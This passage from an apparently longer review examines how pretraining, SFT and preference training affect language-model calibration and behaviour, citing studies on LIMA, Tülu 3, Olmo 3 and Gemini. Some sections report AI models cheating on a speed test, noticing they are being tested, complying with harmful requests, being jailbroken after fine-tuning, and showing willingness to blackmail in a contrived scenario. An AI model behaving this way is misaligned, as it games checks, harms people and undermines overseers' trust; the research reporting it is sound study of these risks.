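The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* addresses both problems. Nakkiran and colleagues group a model's possible answers by meaning and define its confidence as the total probability of the most likely meaning. Sampled confidence is an estimate of this total.

Suppose that on questions where this confidence is 70%, the model is right only 60% of the time. A simple rule would then lower its loss: whenever the confidence is 70%, scale down every string with the top meaning until their total probability is 60%. Let $v$ be the confidence, $a$ the accuracy at that confidence, and $e^{\tau}$ the factor applied to the top meaning before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The rule changes the average loss by

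$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\big(1 - v + v e^{\tau}\big) - a\tau$$

The slope of this curve at $\tau = 0$ is $v - a$. If the model is overconfident, a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, and if it is underconfident, a small positive $\tau$ lowers it. When $v = a$, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no correction of any size lowers the loss. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated, in this sense, exactly when no rule that adjusts the top meaning according to its confidence can lower the loss.

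In the example, the best correction, $\tau = -0.44$, lowers the loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version. For cross-entropy, if the best correction would lower the loss by $G$ per answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is at most about $\sqrt{G/2}$. With a reduction of 0.023, that limit is about 11 points, close to the actual gap of 10.

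*Why language models hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, contains a simpler argument of the same kind. If the probability of every text above some probability threshold is multiplied by a common factor, the slope of the loss with respect to that factor equals the difference between how often the model's own texts exceed the threshold and how often real texts do. If these rates differ, some rescaling lowers the loss. The argument guarantees less because it applies to a single threshold instead of every level of confidence.

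### Which steps are proved

The theorem doesn't say that training ever produces a model with no correction left. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no correction to its confidence lowers the loss | Proved |
| Training on cross-entropy leaves no correction that the model could easily learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
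| The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict its own spread of answers | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit could carry it out |

The assumption in the second row is fairly mild. It requires only that pretraining has already made any easy improvements, not that the model is the best possible.

The third row matters because a model writes one token at a time, so it has to start correcting its confidence before the answer is complete. Suppose the top answer to a question is Lyon, with 70%, and the alternative is Nice. The model begins with "Lyon" 35% of the time, "Nice" 15% and "It's" 50%, and after "It's" it names Lyon 70% of the time. To bring Lyon down to 60%, the model must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

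$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

where $g$ is the chance that an answer continuing from that token ends up as Lyon. Here $g$ is 1 for "Lyon", 0 for "Nice" and 0.7 for "It's". After rescaling, the three openings have probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. The same rule applied after "It's" gives Lyon 60% there, so its total is 60% too. The arithmetic is easy if the model can work out $g$ from the first token onwards. The proof shows that a small addition to the network could do it, but not that training would find that addition.

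Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on school mathematics problems with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small adapter on each model to predict the spread of its final answers from the question alone, using samples from the model and no correct answers. Where the adapter predicted the spread well, the base model was usually well calibrated. The main failures came when the model reasoned step by step before answering, and on hard problems a model often can't predict its answer before doing the reasoning. The result supports the mechanism, though it rests on 15 combinations of model and answer style from one model family.

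Even for base models, the theory covers only the probability of the top answer, not the probabilities of all the answers, and it applies only to questions similar to the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect base models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the theory predicts that it can preserve calibration. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration from RLHF and DPO, which use other objectives, but does not rule it out. A comparison of three related Mistral models fits the prediction. However, Tan and colleagues found that different post-training methods all impaired the calibration of Olmo 2, so using the pretraining loss may not be enough to preserve calibration in practice.

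### How reward training sharpens probabilities

A stronger argument against rewards comes from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies each answer's starting probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to one. The objective scores each answer $y$ as its reward $r(y)$ minus a penalty of $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. At the optimum, this score must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving a little probability from one answer to another would raise the total. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as tilting the starting model by the reward.

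With two answers, this multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Suppose a calibrated model gives its answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the more likely answer gets one more point of reward, and $\beta = 0.5$. The odds grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the probability of the more likely answer from 0.7 to about 0.95. That answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the model's confidence in it is now about 25 points too high.

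This is the same operation as the correction in the calibration theorem, with $\tau = \Delta r/\beta = 2$. Cross-entropy training would set $\tau$ to make confidence match accuracy, which for a calibrated model means $\tau = 0$. Reward training sets it to raise the score, which in this example increases the cross-entropy loss by 0.30 per question. If the model samples its answers, its score rises from 58% correct to 68%, because it gives its second choice less often.

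Even a grader that never makes mistakes would cause sharpening. Suppose it gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. On questions where the likelier of two answers is right 70% of the time, that answer earns 0.7 points on average and the other earns 0.3. The model can't tell which questions are the exceptions, so for new questions it can learn only the average difference of 0.4 points. The table applies the formula to a model that starts out calibrated.

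| Likelier answer is right | Its probability after training, $\beta = 0.5$ | Its probability after training, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 92% |
| 70% | 84% | 99% |
| 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak, reward training nearly erases the difference between a 60% guess and a 90% one. With no penalty, any advantage in expected reward pushes an answer's probability to 100%, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods for training on checkable answers omit the penalty.

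Human preferences produce the same effect. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) shows that it persists even when the reward model represents those preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, and the starting model already suggests coffee 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, coffee's reward is $\log(7/3)$ higher than tea's. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF multiplies the starting odds of 7 to 3 by 7/3, so the model then suggests coffee 84% of the time.

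Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's answers are. The optimum is then proportional to $\exp(r(y))$, which gives coffee a probability of exactly 70% in the example. When they trained Llama-2-7B with a version of this method, the divergence between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences was 1.57, compared with 2.23 after standard RLHF. So sharpening comes from the usual objective, not from reinforcement learning in general. But a model that matches preferences can still be miscalibrated, because 70% of people can prefer a wrong answer.

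DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so in theory it sharpens probabilities in the same way. Its cross-entropy loss does not prevent this because, as Xie and colleagues explain, it fits the probability that people prefer one answer to another, not the probability of the answer itself. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, relative to the same ratio in the starting model.

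Reinforcement learning might in principle improve a reasoning model's calibration by favouring chains of reasoning in which the final confidence matches the model's accuracy. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) tested whether Qwen3 models produced such reasoning before training, by sampling their reasoning and examining the probability of the token that stated the final decision. The researchers concluded that rewarding right answers could only reinforce reasoning that already ended with high confidence, and so could not improve calibration.

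Training usually stops before reaching the end point these formulas describe. How much a model changes depends on the rewards, the penalty and the number of steps, so the formulas predict the direction of the change better than its size.

### Calibrated guesses in confident words

Imitation can both preserve calibration and teach a model to guess, as the ideal imitator in Gao's prize example does. If it named A less than half the time, its loss would rise, because demonstrators who know the winner name A in half of such cases. Writing "probably A" would also raise its loss, because the demonstrators never wrote that.

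The calibration theorem holds for any way of sorting answers, including into hedged and unhedged ones. If no correction would lower a model's loss, the probability it gives to hedging will match how often the demonstrators hedged on similar prompts, regardless of its own uncertainty. The same cross-entropy training that matches the probability of "A" to how often A is right also matches the model's tone to that of people who knew the answer.

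The two camps measure different kinds of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues study sampled confidence and explicitly exclude confidence stated in words from their theory.

A calibrated base model can't avoid giving some false answers. According to *Why language models hallucinate*, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By contrast, a program could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text, because people don't write that way.

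Reward training can teach a model to abstain by penalizing errors. The model's probabilities then no longer match what informed people would write, but the user gets a more honest reply.

### Why a thousand examples may fall outside the theory

The prediction about SFT assumes that the model's loss on the kind of questions used to test it is close to the lowest it could easily reach. Nakkiran and colleagues use this condition to explain why base models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Language model developers stop pretraining before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue training while the held-out loss gets worse.

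LIMA's training looks more like the second case, because its held-out loss rose while its answers improved. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report the rise as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples. They saw the same thing with LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters and with other mixtures of training data. They acknowledge that rising perplexity normally indicates overfitting.

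LIMA probably became overconfident in its next-token predictions, so a simple correction, such as slightly flattening all its probabilities, would have lowered its held-out loss. If that is right, the theory no longer gives any reason to expect LIMA to be well calibrated.

Rising perplexity doesn't prove that LIMA's factual answers were miscalibrated. The Stack Exchange answers in its training set averaged more than 500 tokens, most of which have more to do with wording than with facts. LIMA also learned from how-to articles, stories and the researchers' own answers, so it may simply have moved away from the style of a forum post. Loss can also rise while calibration stays perfect. If half of all events have a 95% chance of happening and the other half have a 45% chance, a forecaster who gives each event its true chance has an average loss of 0.44. One who gives every event a 70% chance is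 just as well calibrated but has a loss of 0.61.

Evidence from other small or repeated fine-tuning runs is mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well various confidence scores separate good answers from bad ones, and found that this could worsen considerably from one pass over the data to the next. Average token probability held up better. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, it scored 0.06 before SFT, 0.36 after one pass and 0.35 at the end, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is ideal. These results only measure ranking, and a model can rank its answers well while being overconfident about all of them.

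Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied how often two independent answers to the same prompt agree. The imitator's answers would agree 38% of the time in the example with three candidates. They prove that a model's agreement rate differs from that of the source of its training data by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the model and the source. With too few examples, SFT can leave answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Three of the four assistants they tested initially gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents. After enough SFT on real responses, all four were close to the human rate. The results fit the view that SFT moves probabilities towards its data when there is enough of it, though matching the spread of answers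 isn't the same as being calibrated.

A thousand demonstrations give a model very little training signal to correct its confidence in facts. Correcting the overconfidence in the earlier example, from 70% to 60%, would reduce the expected loss by 0.023 nats per answer. If each of LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations contained one such answer, the total reduction would be about 23 nats, spread over some 750,000 tokens. Any good calibration in a model like LIMA therefore probably comes from pretraining rather than the demonstrations.

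The theorem suggests directly testing whether a correction to the model's confidence, fitted on one set of factual questions, lowers the loss on another set. If it does, stopping training when the held-out loss is lowest might improve calibration, though the assistant may then be less helpful.

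## Direct comparisons of models with and without preference training

Testing whether demonstrations can replace preference training requires models that share a base model and differ only in their later training. Few comparisons meet this standard. Together, the comparisons suggest that whether demonstrations are enough depends on the task. With enough suitable examples, models trained only on demonstrations do well on tests of safety and factual recall, but they fall behind preference-trained models on mathematics and on writing answers that judges prefer.

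### Style comes before skill

Studies from 2023 and 2024 used models far weaker than today's, but they exposed a problem with win rates like LIMA's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated these models highly, yet the models did no better on standard benchmarks than the base models they came from. They had learned to write fluent, confident, well-structured answers, though some were completely wrong. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers brought their style still closer to ChatGPT's, but their accuracy on Natural Questions did not improve and in some cases fell.

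Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran a similar test on LIMA's own data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked examples of either school mathematics (GSM8K) or two-step questions, such as which government post an actress in a certain film later held. They checked the answers, then asked GPT-4o to choose between the two models' responses, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

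| | LIMA's 1,000 examples | 1,000 examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions, correct | 21% | 36% |
| Two-step questions, preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o as judge almost always preferred the less accurate model, which was right only a third as often as the other. The more accurate model had learned GSM8K's terse format of sub-questions, a row of hash marks and a number, which probably made GPT-4o less likely to prefer its answers. On the two-step questions, GPT-4o's preference agreed with the accuracy scores. A win rate alone therefore doesn't show which model is more accurate.

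Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with the number of demonstrations $D$. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, two-step questions, coding or instruction following. A power law fitted the results well:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The curve gives an accuracy of 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by $10^{1/b}$, which is about 1.35 for this model on mathematics and almost the same on two-step questions. The factor is between 1.1 and 1.2 for instruction following, depending on the training data, and 1.1 for coding. The law can't hold indefinitely, since the mathematics curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, but it gives no reason to treat 1,000 examples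 as enough.

GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore seems right about format but wrong, or at least too strong, about reasoning. Some of the improvement in reasoning could still come from drawing out what the model could already do, since a 545-byte program more than doubled Olmo3-32B's score on the same test. Because Raghavendra and colleagues used only SFT, their results show that a thousand demonstrations can be too few, but not that preference training would have been better than more demonstrations.

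### How much fits in the last layer

A newer experiment tried to measure how much of an assistant's training is superficial. The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal summary of the text so far, a vector $h$, into a score for each possible next token by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze everything else in Llama 2 and trained only an addition to that matrix:

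$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

Chen and colleagues adjusted $\Delta W$, an addition to the base model, until the model's token probabilities were as close as possible to those of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's RLHF version. $\Delta W$ can change which words the model picks but not how it processes the text beforehand. They count any of Llama-2-Chat's behavior that $\Delta W$ reproduces as superficial.

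| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Base model | New last layer only | Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score on dangerous requests (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new last layer reproduced all of the safety improvement. Averaged over this model and a 13-billion-parameter one, it reproduced 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 58% of the gain on mathematics. On a problem about the total cost of some pastries, the base model just added up three prices per dozen. With the new last layer, it set out the steps as Llama-2-Chat does, which helped it work out each subtotal correctly, but it then added \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$894 instead of \$694.

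"Superficial" here refers to where a change is made. A change to the last layer alone can still hold a lot of information, because that layer has about 131 million weights in this model. Chen and colleagues also took the information from a model already trained with RLHF, so their experiment can't show that a few demonstrations could contain it.

### Scores after each stage of training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models after each stage of post-training, so anyone can see what the stages after SFT add. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) both used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards that a program can check. Olmo 3 comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length first. The table gives scores after each stage.

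| Test | Tülu 3 70B | Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 82 → 83 → 83 | 88 → 87 → 89 | 84 → 81 → 94 |
| Chat preference (AlpacaEval 2) | 26 → 50 → 50 | 42 → 70 → 60 | 69 → 79 → 69 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 54 → 62 → 63 | 74 → 87 → 93 | 96 → 96 → 96 |
| Safety (average of several tests) | 94 → 89 → 88 | 92 → 89 → 90 | 65 → 65 → 84 |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 49 → 46 → 47 | 24 → 29 → 25 | 33 → 37 → 31 |

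Preference training made its largest difference on chat. DPO nearly doubled Tülu 3's win rate and raised Olmo Instruct's by 28 points, as one would expect if judging responses is easier than writing them. These gains should be discounted somewhat because language models, not people, labeled Tülu 3's preference pairs, and a language model also judges AlpacaEval. DPO may partly have trained for what that kind of judge prefers. In both Olmo models, the final stage of reinforcement learning then lowered chat preference scores by about ten points while raising scores on harder mathematics.

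In mathematics, the content of the demonstrations matters more than the table suggests. On AIME 2025, a hard competition, Olmo Instruct, which was trained on short answers, rose from 8% after SFT to 23% after DPO and 58% at the end of training. Olmo Think, a model of the same size whose demonstrations included long written-out reasoning, scored 66% after SFT alone. Later stages raised its score to 78%.

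The gains in instruction following came mainly from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Olmo Think's IFEval score fell after DPO, then rose 13 points with reinforcement learning. On IFBench, a similar test that the developers held out, it scored 37% after SFT, 34% after DPO and 68% at the end of training. Preference training helped much only in the smallest Tülu 3 model, where DPO raised the IFEval score from 73% to 81%.

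Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone does best on safety. Tülu 3 was safest right after SFT at all three of its sizes, and so was the larger Olmo Instruct. Tülu 3's demonstrations included about 111,000 on refusing harmful requests and related matters, whereas LIMA had thirteen. The exception, Olmo Think, was much less safe after SFT than the other two, and most of its later improvement came from a longer run of reinforcement learning.

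No stage of Tülu 3's post-training greatly improved its recall of facts about people and things, which PopQA tests. This fits the view that such knowledge comes from pretraining. Its TruthfulQA score did rise, from 56% after SFT to 68% after DPO, but a model can raise that score by no longer repeating common misconceptions, without learning anything new.

Each later stage in these comparisons adds data and computing time to what came before, so they don't compare demonstrations and preferences on equal terms. The SFT columns also don't show what a small dataset can do, because Tülu 3 used about 939,000 demonstrations and each Olmo 3 version used more than two million. Models wrote a large share of the answers in these demonstrations, including GPT-4o and Claude for Tülu 3, and QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 for Olmo 3.

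### The same examples, used in different ways

In one experiment, Ettinger and colleagues held the data fixed. They had a 32-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model answer the same prompts, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. They then continued training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think model in two ways. SFT on the larger model's answers lowered its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs of answers instead raised the average to 72.9, and raised the AIME 2025 score from 59% to 66%.

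The larger Qwen model was stronger, averaging 83.2 on those benchmarks, yet fine-tuning on its answers hurt performance. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that these answers were still weaker than the ones Olmo had already learned from, and conclude that imitation was close to "saturation". DPO worked because Olmo could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers when it could no longer learn from the good ones alone. This is evidence for learning from negative examples, which explained none of the results in the experiments on forgetting. But Olmo had already trained on more than two million demonstrations, so its saturation is only weak evidence about a model trained on a thousand.

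A narrower task gave the opposite result. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained models to fill gaps in computer code, pairing each correct completion with a plausible wrong one. SFT on the correct completions alone matched ORPO, a method that combines SFT with a preference loss, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. A completion has to stop exactly where the gap ends. SFT teaches this directly because every demonstration stops in the right place, but DPO can favour any text that differs from the rejected completion, including text that runs on too long.

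The best method can depend on the model, even for the same task. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained two assistants on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and compared each trained assistant with its original version. The table gives win rates excluding ties.

| Further training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
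| DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct training on a reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then direct training on a reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

For Qwen, training on demonstrations produced nearly all of the improvement, and adding the reward afterwards seems to have made the results slightly worse. For Gemma, demonstrations produced no improvement, while the reward produced a large one. Each trained model was compared with the original assistant, not with the other trained models, so small differences between rows mean little. But the difference between the columns is large enough that a developer who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

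Fine-tuning can also weaken an assistant's resistance to misuse, even when the training data is harmless. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. The six were SFT, DPO, ORPO, SFT with a KL penalty, SFT with a tag marking each example as safe or unsafe, and "inoculation prompting", in which half the training prompts openly ask for bad behaviour. They then attacked the models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

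Vennemeyer and colleagues report that attacks succeeded about equally often across training objectives after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but that with more training, SFT and DPO became the most vulnerable and ORPO the least. Their averages only partly support this. On mathematics, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time after SFT, 9.1% after DPO, 6.8% after ORPO and 11.5% with the KL penalty, which was intended to help. On the other three subjects, the rates for all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the differences were within the margin of error. But these averages combine short and long training runs, so they can hide a difference that appears only late. The researchers saw this late divergence on both legal questions and mathematics, and by 400,000 tokens it had begun to show across five models.

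The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled either, since DPO and ORPO were trained on unsafe answers marked as bad and plain SFT was not. It does show that preference training doesn't automatically protect safety, because DPO did no better than SFT. All the models had already been post-trained and had safety training to lose, whereas LIMA started from a base model that had none. LIMA's dataset also isn't small by this study's standards, since one pass over its 750,000 tokens is close to the largest amount of training that Vennemeyer and colleagues tried.

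### Gemini after supervised fine-tuning alone

The strongest recent evidence for demonstrations comes from Google DeepMind. In June 2026 its language model interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual demonstrations. The team compared the results with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

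The team measured how often the models made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, seemed to notice that they were being tested, refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. It also gave them a programming task in which they could cheat on a speed test, and used other models to flag unwanted behaviour in their responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only models scored much like the production models on all of these measures.

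The team had not expected this. It describes the work as informal, warns against extending the claim to other model families, and says future versions of Gemini may differ. Many of the flags on real users' prompts were probably false alarms. Olmo Think's safety score rose by 19 points after SFT, which is a reason to take the warning about other model families seriously.

The result also concerns only safety and conduct, so it doesn't show that the SFT-only models were as good at mathematics or as pleasant to talk to. Google DeepMind did not say how many demonstrations it used. The open projects suggest that a developer's standard set contains a million or more, so there is no reason to think this one was small.

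Who wrote the demonstrations matters more than how many there were. In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team asked why removing bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove the behaviour. It focused on two Gemini traits: "date confusion", in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and a willingness to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training set and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from a different source. The model showed both traits when trained on answers from the production Gemini 3.1 Pro. The traits largely disappeared when it was trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 had a similar effect to Olmo's.

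A small part of the training data could determine whether a model showed a behaviour. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play. When examples of a behaviour are missing, the model apparently acts in a way that is consistent with the rest of its training. Just 89 of Gemini's answers, all to prompts that Gemini or Olmo's teachers had refused, increased blackmail in a model otherwise trained on Olmo's answers.

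A few hundred demonstrations were enough to visibly change how a model behaved, but they also passed on traits that nobody had chosen to demonstrate. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* had earlier found that models that imitated ChatGPT inherited its habits on safety and toxic language along with its style.

The source of the demonstrations also changes what the main Gemini result means. The Google DeepMind team notes that once developers have given a teacher model some behaviour, for instance by reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass on to later models. The teacher in these experiments, the production Gemini 3.1 Pro, had been trained with reinforcement learning. If reward-trained models also wrote much of Gemini's standard set, SFT was passing on the results of earlier reward training rather than replacing it, as in the s1 and LIMO examples.

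### Small sets written by people

Small sets written mostly by people, such as LIMA's, avoid this objection, and several groups have tested LIMA's examples on other base models. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned ten base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets and scored them on twelve benchmarks. Alpaca and UltraChat, whose answers came from OpenAI's models, generally improved the scores, while LIMA's carefully chosen examples brought no substantial gains by comparison.

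The best predictor of improvement was how predictable the training text already was to the base model, with more predictable text raising scores more. A model may learn more easily from another language model's text than from text by many different people. That would fit the finding that SFT does the least damage when the demonstrations are close to what the model would have written itself.

Chen and colleagues came closest to a direct test by fine-tuning Llama 2 on LIMA's examples and comparing the result with Meta's RLHF version of the same base model. These are their results for the 13-billion-parameter size.

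| | Base model | With LIMA's examples | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 6.6% | 11.4% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 23% | 51% | 71% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 4.34 | 4.61 | 1.00 |

LIMA's examples achieved more than half of the full pipeline's gain on TruthfulQA, though only a quarter in the 7-billion-parameter model. They achieved less than a fifth of the gain in mathematics and made the model slightly more harmful, presumably because they taught it to answer whatever it was asked. The fault was in these particular examples rather than in small sets generally, and safety seems easy to demonstrate. URIAL's prompt, which includes safety instructions and one worked refusal, lowered the same model's harm score to 1.23 and its toxicity to zero.

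Llama-2-Chat was trained on far more demonstrations than LIMA as well as on preferences, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of preference training alone. The InstructGPT comparison comes closer, and people clearly preferred the version with RLHF to the one fine-tuned only on demonstrations. So far, small human-written sets have matched preference training in teaching a model to behave like an assistant, which includes answering the question, keeping to a format and, after 30 example dialogues, holding a conversation. They have not matched preference training on the same base model in mathematics, safety or judges' ratings of answer quality.

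Newer base models might need less fine-tuning, but they would make the test harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning in the later part of Olmo 3's pretraining to prepare the model for post-training. If fine-tuning on a thousand human-written examples turned such a model into a good assistant, the result would be partly due to the demonstrations in its pretraining data.

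## What each training stage does to a model's probabilities

Two early reports found that large base models had well-calibrated token probabilities but that the assistants built from them were overconfident, according to He, Cui and colleagues (2023) in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*. The reports were *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

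Kadavath and colleagues also had a simple remedy. A model computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, makes the probabilities more even when $T$ is above 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

They used a temperature of 2.5, which would change probabilities of 95% and 5% on two possible answers to 76% and 24%. The first answer stays ahead, so where the remedy works, the assistant's original probabilities must have been a fair guide to which answers were doubtful, but mostly too extreme.

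Temperature also controls how varied a model's samples are, so it affects confidence measured by how often the model gives the same answer. If a calibrated model assigns a 70% probability to one of two possible answers, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would produce that answer 84% of the time.

### Base models and finished assistants

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They asked multiple-choice questions from MMLU and read off the probability of each of the four answer letters. They ran the post-trained versions both with a plain prompt and with the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's words from the assistant's. These are the averages over the six models:

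| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Post-training made the models 3.7 points more accurate but raised their ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 2.7 points, so the conversational format causes only a small part of the miscalibration. The increase from post-training varied widely between models. With a plain prompt, ECE rose only from 0.06 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.38 for Gemma 3 4B.

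The template may matter because it marks which answers are the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each post-trained model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability the model gave to "true". The models were on average 16 points more confident in answers presented as their own, and their ECE was about 10 points higher. Presenting an answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to get a more cautious assessment of it. The calibration benefit could be smaller for the answers a model actually chooses, because the models were asked about all four options for each question and three were always wrong, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would have reduced ECE.

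The calibration gap between base and post-trained models is larger on harder questions. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested the base and post-trained versions of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro. The base models had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.07, and the post-trained versions between 0.33 and 0.66. Gemma-3-27B's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.48, although its accuracy barely changed (49.4% before, 47.8% after). If the post-trained Gemma was overconfident throughout, it was about 96% sure of its answers on average, and its ECE was close to the 0.52 it would have had if it were certain of every answer.

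These comparisons can't identify the stage responsible, because they show only the combined effect of SFT and everything that followed it.

Part of the difference can also come from format. He and colleagues found that base models without worked examples in the prompt were underconfident on multiple-choice questions, because they often didn't start their answer with a letter at all. The probability of a letter is the product of two things:

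$$P(\text{letter}) = P(\text{answers with a letter}) \times P(\text{this letter} \mid \text{answers with a letter})$$

Suppose a base model starts its answer to a multiple-choice question with a letter half the time, and picks B in 70% of those cases, so its probability for B is 35%. If SFT teaches it to always start with a letter, that probability doubles to 70%, but its confidence in B relative to the other options hasn't changed. Five worked examples in the prompt largely removed this formatting problem, and large base models were then well calibrated.

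One of the pairs tested by He and colleagues isolates the effect of SFT. They compared Meta's original LLaMA models with Vicuna, which its developers made from LLaMA using only SFT on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna had the higher ECE at every size. So SFT can make a model's token probabilities less well calibrated even without reward training, though Vicuna was imitating an assistant that had been through RLHF.

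### Following a model through its stages

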